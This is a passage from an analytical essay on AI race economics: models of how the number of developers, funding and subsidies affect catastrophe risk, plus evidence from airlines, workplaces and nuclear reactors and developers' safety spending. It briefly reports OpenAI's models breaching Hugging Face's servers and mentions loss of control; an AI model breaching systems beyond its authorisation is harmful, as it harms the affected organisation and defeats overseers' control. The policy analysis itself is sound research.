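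Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up. Gan calls the resulting reduction in hazard, per month of delay, the value of a month. (Hazard here is the rate at which a catastrophe might occur, added up over the race. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

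*N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, r, is the share of their value that profits lose for each month they are delayed, which Gan sets at 0.25%. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the developers' combined value at the end. κ measures how much finishing earlier helps a developer win that prize. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

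A developer that arrives a month earlier gains r from getting its profits sooner and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. It weighs these gains against only the hazard from its own AI, which Gan assumes is 1/*N* of the industry's total. Multiplying the gains by *N* gives the hurdle above.

The prize is worth three times as much as a developer that doesn't have it, so π is 3/(3 + *N*), or 0.6 for two developers, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four. With three developers the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

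| Developers | *N*r | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle, a month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The research share rises much faster than the hurdle because the value of a month increases only slowly as developers speed up. Four developers would go even faster, but the 5% for safety limits them.

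If a single rule set the same speed for all three developers, they would weigh the whole hazard and ignore the prize, since one of them would win it anyway. Their hurdle would fall to 0.25% a month, the race would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend exactly half their computing on research. The middle row is therefore an assumption, and only the differences between the rows are results. If a full-speed race had less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ would make three developers race that fast. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, although Gan expects a full-speed race to be riskier than these general estimates.

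The winner's gain from arriving first, κ, matters about as much as the number of developers. With three developers, halving κ cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer brings.

### Does a newcomer bring its own danger?

Gan's table assumes that when a fourth developer joins, each developer's AI becomes less dangerous, so the total hazard stays the same unless the developers change speed. This helps isolate the effect on incentives, but in reality a new developer wouldn't make anyone else's AI safer.

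Gan also tries the alternative, in which each developer's AI is as dangerous as it was when there were three. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so adding a fourth makes the others slow down a little. But there are now four possible sources of catastrophe, and if all four developers raced as fast as the original three, the chance of catastrophe would be 84%. They go slightly slower, so the chance is lower, but still above 75%.

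Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion. In the paper's model, each developer chooses how much to restrict its AI. An AI with fewer restrictions is more powerful and more likely to win, but a catastrophe occurs if any AI reaches a certain unknown level of power. The risk therefore depends only on the least restricted AI. A developer with no competitors takes no risk because it has nobody to beat.

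Adding a second developer gives both a reason to loosen their restrictions. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe, and a developer whose AI is 10% more powerful than its only rival's has about 4-to-3 odds of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and about 5% with four. The risk falls because loosening restrictions a little is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it.

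Polborn's result covers only the best equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions, because a single developer that tightened its own would lose ground without making anyone safer.

The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Apart from the units, the prize gives a developer the same reason to hurry in both:

(*N* − 1)ρ / (*N*(*N* + ρ)),

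where ρ is the prize divided by what a developer without the prize would lose in a catastrophe. Gan multiplies this by *N*, because each developer counts only 1/*N* of the hazard. Polborn doesn't, because a developer that goes further than everyone else raises the whole risk and has to consider all of it. With the extra *N*, each new developer strengthens the incentive to hurry. Without it, new developers beyond the second weaken the incentive or leave it unchanged, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss.

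The table shows what each assumption does to Gan's hurdle, with the prize still at three times the loss.

| Developers | Each causes 1/*N* of the hazard | Each causes a fixed amount of hazard | Each counts the whole hazard, as in Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Real AI risk is probably a mixture of risks that developers share and risks that each one adds. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so if a method becomes dangerous above some level of capability, the first developer to reach that level causes the disaster and later ones add little risk. That resembles Polborn's model. But developers also make their own mistakes. More care at Anthropic, for example, could not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaching Hugging Face's servers. Thieves who want a powerful model also need only one developer with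 poor security. For risks like these, each additional developer adds some danger even if nobody speeds up.

Even if Polborn is right about how the number of competitors affects risk, a strategically funded newcomer could still raise it. In the model, the developer that most wants to win determines how reckless everyone is, because the others have to match it. In the example above, the benefit of a third developer disappears if the newcomer values winning about 11% more than the other two. If it values winning twice as much, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7% to 11%. A government may have different and stronger reasons than a pension fund for wanting the same developer to win.

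Polborn's later work is closer to Gan's. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed.

### When two developers can agree to wait

In the models so far, each developer makes one choice and sticks to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a developer moving at full speed. While the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits.

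Whether developers race or keep pace with safety research depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *a* be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The two cutoffs for the danger of racing are (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

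If racing brings disaster at a rate below 0.5, the two developers can't keep to a safe pace, because either would do better by racing. Above 1, they can keep to a safe pace, and always racing no longer makes sense for both, since a developer on the edge of safety would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, because each developer will wait if it expects the other to do the same and will race otherwise.

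A lone developer isn't necessarily safer in this model. If its profits grew at the same rate *a*, it would race whenever the disaster rate was below 1. Two developers can hold back at any disaster rate above 0.5, because each one's progress cancels part of what the other gains from racing. Polborn's lone developer is safe only because a more powerful AI earns it nothing extra when it has no rival.

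Restraint is harder when progress is secret. Suppose developers see each other's models only six months after training. A developer that abandons the safe pace can work at full speed for six months before its rival reacts. If the safe pace is half of full speed, the developer gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the disaster rate is between the two cutoffs, developers can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could shorten the delay by examining models before release.

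Fudenberg and Koh don't model a third developer, but adding one would probably make this harder, since each developer would have to worry about two secret programmes. The newcomer's intentions would matter too. In their model, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research may pause while its rival catches up, because it expects both to keep a safe pace afterwards. If the rival has a government behind it and would never slow down, pausing just gives away the lead.

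Competition can also make developers wait for one another. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two developers that can either release a model now or test it first. The first to release gets more customers. But if the two models are similar, the second developer learns from the first one's experience whether its own is safe.

In a simplified example with two developers, a safe model earns $20bn if released first and $12bn if released second. If one model is unsafe, so is the other, and the first developer to release pays $30bn in damages. With a 15% chance that the models are unsafe, going first is worth $12.5bn on average (0.85 × $20bn − 0.15 × $30bn) and waiting is worth $10.2bn. With a 30% chance, going first is worth $5bn and waiting is worth $8.4bn.

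Choi and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model. As the chance that an AI model is unsafe rises, the two developers go from releasing too early to holding back more than would maximise their joint profits. When the risk is high enough, neither releases at first, whether or not they compete. Fear of missing out can also make both release early, even though each would have waited if it had expected the other to wait.

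This argument only works if the first developer pays for enough of the harm. If the damages in the example were $3bn instead of $30bn, going first would be better even with a 70% chance that the models were unsafe. The argument also assumes that developers can withdraw an unsafe model. Moonshot and Mistral, for example, can't recall the weights they have published.

### A competitor that trails

All these models assume that developers are equally strong, either at the start or on average, though a few also cover what happens once one is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' public race, the winner's level of safety depends only on its lead over the team in second place. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. A team in third place has no effect, so saving it from bankruptcy would not make the race more dangerous, but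 giving it enough money to overtake the second team could.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe similarly describes competitive pressure as how much a competitor improves its chance of winning by trying a little harder. The improvement is small for a competitor far ahead or far behind, but can be large when two are close. *Information Hazards in AI Races* applies this to what rivals know about each other. Developers compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners when they discover they are close.

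Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a distant follower matters. Suppose one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing. It will finish about four years after the others and have about a 1% chance of winning the prize. The other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is close to the 53% in a race between two, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because Gan divides the hazard differently. Conversely, money that turned this follower into a full-speed competitor would raise the chance of catastrophe in the model by 18 percentage points.

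By this reasoning, keeping Mistral in the race at its present distance from the leaders adds little pressure, while Meta adds more because its advertising money keeps it close to the frontier.

A follower might still be reckless itself, because it has less to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 338 people, recruited online and matched in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who got furthest won a prize worth £2.

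A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players still chose unsafe development in 64% of decisions in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

The evidence that falling behind caused this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players in the 90% group were more careful than those in the 60% group, and whether people's general taste for risk predicted their choices. They found neither effect. They looked at race position afterwards. In one of their full analyses, if both players had just chosen safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would take a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely significant (p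 = 0.048), and it wasn't significant in a similar analysis that left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafely again.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the full analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80–90%, again if the player's own last move had been safe and the two were about level. But when Fernández Domingos and Han used the type of analysis they had originally planned and allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

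The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be unsafe that had little to do with fear. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, and unsafe development paid slightly more in every round, so a player who was certain to lose should always have chosen unsafe development. A failing AI developer could face a similar incentive. If it is about to run out of money, a large claim for damages won't make its owners much poorer, while a successful gamble could save the company.

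Strategic money could therefore make such a developer more careful, by giving it a future to protect, or keep it going long enough to take risks again. The experiment can't show which, because no player could run out of money and one player's setback never harmed the other.

### Would more choice make AI safer?

Some people think more competitors would make AI safer. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that customers can choose safer products only if there are several on offer, and that a few dominant companies would stagnate and gain too much influence over their regulators. Frazier's main example is the telegraph. In the 1880s Western Union, which dominated the American business, charged 38 cents for a ten-word message, while a 20-word message in England cost 25 cents.

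Frazier's two conditions are that customers know how risky each model is and that models differ in safety, price and ability. Companies may already consider risk to some extent when choosing a model. Frazier suggests that some have been slower to adopt xAI's Grok than comparable versions of ChatGPT because they thought Grok was riskier.

Customers put pressure on developers to fix problems they can see. They complain when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday. Once one developer has solved such a problem, its rivals are under pressure to do the same.

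The dangers in the race models are different, because most of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the product. Suppose that releasing an AI system without a final month of tests adds a 0.1% chance of an accident costing the world $1tn. The expected cost is $1bn. A business that would bear a millionth of that expects to lose $1,000, so it will use the untested system if having it a month early is worth $2,000, even if it fully understands the risk.

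Customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did when Anthropic's models refused much of its work on the breach. That was a good use of a less restricted model and is a fair argument for having several developers, but an attacker can switch models just as easily. If developers lose business whenever they refuse a request, more competition will push them to refuse less.

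Frazier's historical evidence also concerns price and quality. Western Union's customers overpaid for poor service, but a badly run telegraph company couldn't cause a worldwide disaster. Frazier accepts that having many frontier developers may make the worst outcomes, including loss of control and the theft of models, more likely, but thinks stagnation is almost certain with only a few companies. That seems too pessimistic for AI, since only three developers were clearly at the frontier in December 2026 and their models were improving very quickly.

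The risk of concentrated power is a better reason to want more competitors. If one company or government controlled far more capable AI than anyone else, it might use that AI to dominate the rest, and careful testing wouldn't prevent that. The race models leave this danger out, so we can't conclude from them that fewer developers would be better overall. In Gan's scenario, a fourth developer adds six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, but it might still be worth having if it reduced the chance of something equally bad, such as a seizure of power, by more than six points.

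The benefit of another competitor probably shrinks as the number of developers grows. A second developer gives customers and governments an alternative, but a fifth adds little to what four already offer. The benefit also depends on who owns the newcomer, because competing developers that share large investors, such as MGX or Amazon, aren't entirely separate centres of power.

A developer in another country can spread power more effectively, sometimes without being at the frontier. A French ministry that can run Mistral's models on its own computers is less exposed to decisions in Washington.

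## Do better-funded developers buy safety or speed?

A developer can spend new money on safety research or on reaching powerful AI sooner, and most developers do some of both. In economic models, the balance depends on how many rivals the developer has and on whether safety or performance gains more from extra computing power. Studies of airlines and workplaces suggest that companies short of cash tend to neglect safety. AI developers publish too little to show whether better-funded ones are more careful.

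### Rich firms with few rivals, and with many

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. In their model, when the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

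Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, however many firms there are. It makes the AGI they build safer if there are fewer firms than a critical number, and more dangerous if there are more firms than that.

A simplified model of the race reproduces this pattern. A firm's chance of reaching AGI in any month is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its budget that goes to speed. If a firm that spends 25% of its budget on speed wins, the risk of disaster is 25%. The winner gets $100bn unless there is a disaster, which costs every firm $100bn. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A poor firm working alone would take ten years on average to reach AGI if it spent its whole budget on speed. A rich firm, with ten times the budget, would take one year on average.

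| Firms | Risk of disaster, poor firms | Risk of disaster, rich firms | Average wait for AGI, poor firms | Average wait, rich firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | 10 years | 11 months |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | 6 years | 7 months |

(With *N* firms, each firm's speed share *s* solves (3*N* − 1)*ks*² − ((*N* − 1)*k* − 4)*s* = 1, where *k* is 1 for poor firms and 10 for rich ones.)

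When there are two rich firms, each gains from AGI on average. Each has a 39.5% chance of gaining $100bn (half of 79%) and a 21% chance of losing $100bn, for an expected gain of about $18bn. Getting that gain sooner is one reason to spend on speed. But rich firms will have AGI soon anyway, so this reason matters less to them and they spend more on safety.

With four rich firms, the arrival of AGI costs each of them about $9bn on average, so each has a reason to restrain itself and delay AGI. But a rich firm can't delay it for long when its three rivals are rich too, so it restrains itself less than a poor firm would.

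In this example the critical number is the prize divided by the loss, plus 2. If a disaster cost each firm only $10bn, perhaps because its owners can't lose more than they have invested, the critical number would be 12. Extra money would then make a race between three firms safer, cutting the risk from 42% to 38%. Both figures are well above the 25% in the table, because firms with less to lose take more risk at any level of wealth.

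Even below the critical number, larger budgets can make a disaster more likely in the near term. With two firms, the tenfold increase in budgets cuts the risk of disaster once AGI arrives from 24% to 21%. But it also makes AGI likely to arrive soon, so the chance of a disaster within five years rises from 5% to 19%. If governments or outside researchers would have used the extra years to prepare, the lower risk on arrival may not make up for the lost time.

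The example also assumes that risk depends on how a firm divides its budget, not on how much it spends on safety. If a given amount of safety spending provided the same protection at any speed of development, extra money would reduce the risk in more cases.

### Racing at an expected loss

The four rich firms in the example keep racing even though each has an expected loss of $9bn when AGI arrives. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If one firm left and the others carried on as before, it would lose its chance of the prize but still face the 27% risk, and its expected loss would rise to $27bn.

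Dziuda's argument applies better to founders and governments than to shareholders. A shareholder who fears only for the value of the stake can avoid that loss by selling, but selling doesn't protect someone who expects a disaster to reach everyone or who fears a foreign winner. A strategic funder may therefore keep paying for a race it wishes had never started.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar result using the theory of investment under uncertainty. Under that theory, investors should normally wait when an outcome is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. In Tan's model, competition makes developers deploy early even though the risk-adjusted value of deployment is negative.

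Some leaders of AI companies describe their position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of when two firms stop.

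In their model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once the danger is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival will stop too. If both firms are known to be rational and each can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because one can stop there, confident that the other will follow.

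That confidence disappears if a firm thinks its rival might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh combine this doubt with a delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. When trust is low, both firms race until there is a disaster, even if both are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

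A backer with aims beyond profit could reduce this trust, because a developer backed by a determined state looks more like the kind that never stops. The rival may then carry on, because stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger. In the war of attrition described earlier, such a backer made the rival leave the market.

### A cautious public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government can sometimes improve matters by entering the race with its own cautious project. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and may encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

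In the simplified race, a public project does little to make private firms more careful. Suppose four rich firms face a public project with ten times the budget of any one of them, and the project spends only 5% of its money on speed. The project wins about a third of the time, and the overall risk falls from 27% to 20%. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the public project sometimes winning, because each private firm cuts its own risk by only a third of a percentage point. With only two private firms, each would become slightly less careful, and its own risk would rise from 21% to 24%, although the overall risk would still fall.

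A cautious public project therefore needs enough money to have a real chance of winning while spending nearly all of it on safety. The national champions in Europe, Canada and South Korea are far too small to do this, and they aren't obviously meant to be cautious. South Korea's contest, for example, sets a performance target, and an official who has to meet it will probably resent a budget that goes almost entirely to safety.

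Private firms could have a similar effect. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This helps explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since no company has to commit first if a rule binds them all.

### When computing gets cheaper

Strategic funders often give developers computing power or money to buy it, as Shanghai does with its vouchers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how cheaper computing power affects safety.

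Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

*A* × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ,

where performance is *B* × (performance computing)^β. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to keep a stronger system safe.

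For identical developers, cheaper computing improves safety if θ is less than α/β and worsens it if θ is greater. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the computing doubles the output of either safety or performance work. A developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, then buys four times as much computing for each. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If θ is 1, the odds stay the same. If θ is 2, the doubled performance makes the system four times as hard to keep safe, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 67%.

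Nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness training and harmlessness training benefited similarly from larger models. This is mildly encouraging, but those models were far weaker than today's, and scale may make it easier to teach a chatbot to refuse bad requests but harder to control a very capable agent.

### Whom to subsidise

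In theory, a funder can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes by giving a single developer a large enough subsidy. The other developers then have almost no chance of winning, so the favoured one can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety. A smaller subsidy may instead increase the risk. Reaching near-zero risk also requires that developers want performance only in order to win. A developer that valued a stronger model for its own sake would keep spending on performance even when its rivals had little chance of winning.

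Paying for a lead so large that a developer can safely relax would be an attractive plan for a single very rich funder. It works less well when the United States, China and the Gulf all have money to spend and prefer different developers, because no developer then gets that far ahead. Their combined spending may just make the race closer.

The effect of an ordinary subsidy on safety depends partly on which developer receives it. In one set of simulations by Jensen and colleagues, one developer is twice as good as the other at turning computing into performance, and whoever gets the subsidy pays half price. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and gives both more reason to neglect safety. Subsidising the stronger one is better, though when the trade-off is steepest, subsidising neither is better still. Subsidising the weaker developer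 makes sense mainly when safety and performance improve together, because it then has less need to skimp on safety to keep up.

National champions and other followers are the weaker developers in this comparison, so their governments need either the trade-off to be mild or their champions to stay so far behind that the leaders ignore them.

In the model, subsidising the more reckless developer can be safer than subsidising the careful one. A subsidy to the careful developer puts pressure on its reckless rival, which then cuts more corners. Subsidising the rival instead relieves that pressure, and the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the careful developer is careful because it thinks a disaster would harm it more, it is often better to subsidise the reckless one. If it is careful because it thinks safety is harder to achieve, subsidising it works reliably only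 if the difference in beliefs is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster.

It would be unwise to base policy on this result. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of input values and reported the patterns that held in all of them. Developers in their model also can't enter or leave the race, though strategic money may cause them to do either. The later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a critical number, which the earlier model lacks, because it varies the number of firms and lets them care about when AGI arrives.

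Money spent on safety research doesn't necessarily remove the temptation to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two developers who can keep pace with safety research, always racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as a developer at full speed. Gan finds that making every racing developer use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

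### Airlines, workplaces and nuclear reactors

Other industries have better data than AI does on how companies' finances relate to accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and more incidents, the regulators' term for lesser mishaps. The link was strongest among smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) found no significant link between airlines' profits and their safety.

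Rose's correlation may not mean that low profits cause accidents. A crash can also reduce profits by frightening away passengers, though Rose reduced this problem by comparing accidents with profits from the year before. A badly managed airline may also both lose money and neglect maintenance, in which case giving it more money might not make it safer.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) addressed this more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, using injury records from American workplaces. They looked at companies that gained or lost cash for reasons that had little to do with how well they treated their workers. Injury rates rose after companies lost cash and fell after they gained it. Companies with more debt also had more injuries.

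Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less. Shareholders should therefore want to prevent injuries, so it looks as if companies short of cash skimp on safety even when it is a good investment. The benefits of maintenance and training come later, and a company that has to pay its lenders this month may not be able to wait. A strategic funder that relieved such a shortage could make the company safer even if the funder didn't care about safety.

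Debt doesn't always have this effect. In a later study with Nicole Nestoriak, Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, even though these buyouts usually add a lot of debt. The new owners may manage the company better, or care less about meeting the next quarter's profit forecast.

Evidence from nuclear power also complicates the answer. Around 2000, as several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices set to cover their costs, a fairly soft budget constraint. The new owners depended on what they could earn in the market, and some politicians feared they would cut spending on safety.

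*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that weren't. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so the study used warning signs such as fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some of these measures it improved.

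A likely explanation is that a reactor with safety problems has to shut down, and a shutdown is expensive for an owner that gets paid only for the electricity it sells. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that competition and consolidation raised the output of American reactors by about 10%, mostly because the reactors shut down less often and for less time. Careful maintenance could improve both safety and output.

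Rose's study and Cohn and Wardlaw's seem to show that more money makes firms safer, while Hausman finds that a tighter budget did not make reactors less safe. The findings differ because an airline that can't pay its bills is in a different position from a profitable reactor whose owner has lost the right to pass on its costs. Together, the studies suggest that running out of cash is bad for safety, but that protection from market discipline isn't especially good for it.

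OpenAI resembles the struggling airline more than Anthropic does. If OpenAI's investors kept hesitating, it might be tempted to cut safety work that doesn't help sell its next model, and a rescue by the UAE or Amazon could prevent that. The same rescue would also pay for larger training runs, which could produce a model that endangers people who don't use it. An airline can't use new money to create a comparable risk.

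The incentives that kept the reactors safe are weaker in AI as well. Nuclear operators answered to a strict regulator that could shut them down, and they lost sales when problems arose. AI developers also lose sales when their models are unreliable, but they may gain sales by skipping a month of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that prioritize speed.

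### What AI developers spend on safety

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how much computing a frontier developer uses for safety. Safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems did largely on their own took about 12% in the same week.

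The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes letting outside evaluators check such numbers. The figure is rough for now because Anthropic relied on best-effort labels, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The company manages its computing as a single pool and doesn't normally plan it by type of work. Some research also makes a model both safer and more capable, so its label can depend on who assigns it.

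One week of data can't show whether safety's share of research computing rose as Anthropic grew richer, but the amount spent on it almost certainly did. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39bn to $5.56bn in the year to mid-2026. If research's share of that spending didn't fall, spending on safety must have risen unless safety took more than 24% of research computing a year earlier.

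The 6% is a lot of money. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, safety work used about $240m of computing in the second quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because the 73% includes computing for free users and the company's own staff. The $240m also excludes salaries and the cost of delaying or limiting releases, which Anthropic says it did while safety measures caught up.

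Whether to judge a developer's safety effort by the amount of computing it uses or by its share of the total depends on how safety research works. In Gan's main model, progress on safety depends on the share, so a developer that doubles its budget but divides it the same way makes no extra progress on safety. In a variant where progress depends on the amount, more computing helps safety even if the share stays the same, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 59% instead of 75%. These figures, like those in Gan's other paper, are only illustrative.

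Giving safety a larger share of computing would help more. In the main model, raising that share from 5% of all computing to about 15%, by taking computing away from customers, cuts the chance from 75% to 58%. Using more of the extra computing early cuts it to about 51%, because what developers learn early protects every later AI model.

Gan also concludes that the extra computing should usually come from customers rather than from research into stronger models, if customers could use all the computing that research will eventually free. Taking it from research delays everything that a finished system would provide. But once research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing, slowing it a little causes so little delay that the extra computing should come from research. Anthropic's 73% is above that threshold, although its true research share may not be.

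Anthropic doesn't seem eager to give up speed for safety on its own. Mowshowitz reads its filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says the company will slow its frontier research only if the whole industry does. Anthropic wrote the filing for prospective investors, so the filing may understate what the company would do for safety.

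OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team doing this research broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

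Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less as the company grew. Spread evenly over four years, the promised 20% is 5% of the 2023 stock of computing each year. If OpenAI's computing tripled annually, that fixed amount would be about 1.7% of the total in the second year and 0.2% in the fourth. New money can buy safety as well as speed only if the pledge is a share of future computing.

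In 2024, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for a pledge to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the share of research computing that Anthropic reported using for safety. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits of their safety controls, but Gan points out that it sets no minimum for safety research.

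## What do strategic funders ask of the developers they fund?

Strategic funders have asked AI developers to use their chips, build data centres on their territory and keep headquarters in their countries. Few of the publicly known terms are about safety, and ordinary investors don't seem to have asked for more.

### Votes, board seats and chips

An investor who puts a lot of money into a company can usually ask for votes, a board seat and regular financial reports. A state or a supplier may care more about how the company operates, such as where it trains its models and whose chips it buys.

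Anthropic has given its strategic backers hardly any formal power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining votes, and "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares. These partners include Amazon and Google, whose shares gain votes only if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

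Amazon probably doesn't much mind lacking a large voting stake in Anthropic. It wants Anthropic to buy its computing, and it can write that into a supply contract. A large voting stake would also attract scrutiny from competition regulators. Even without votes, a supplier can influence a developer that needs its next delivery of chips.

The Chinese state has kept more formal rights for less money. Its national AI fund supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's June round and was the only outside investor to keep its votes. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state seems to have been interested mainly in what ByteDance's apps show people.

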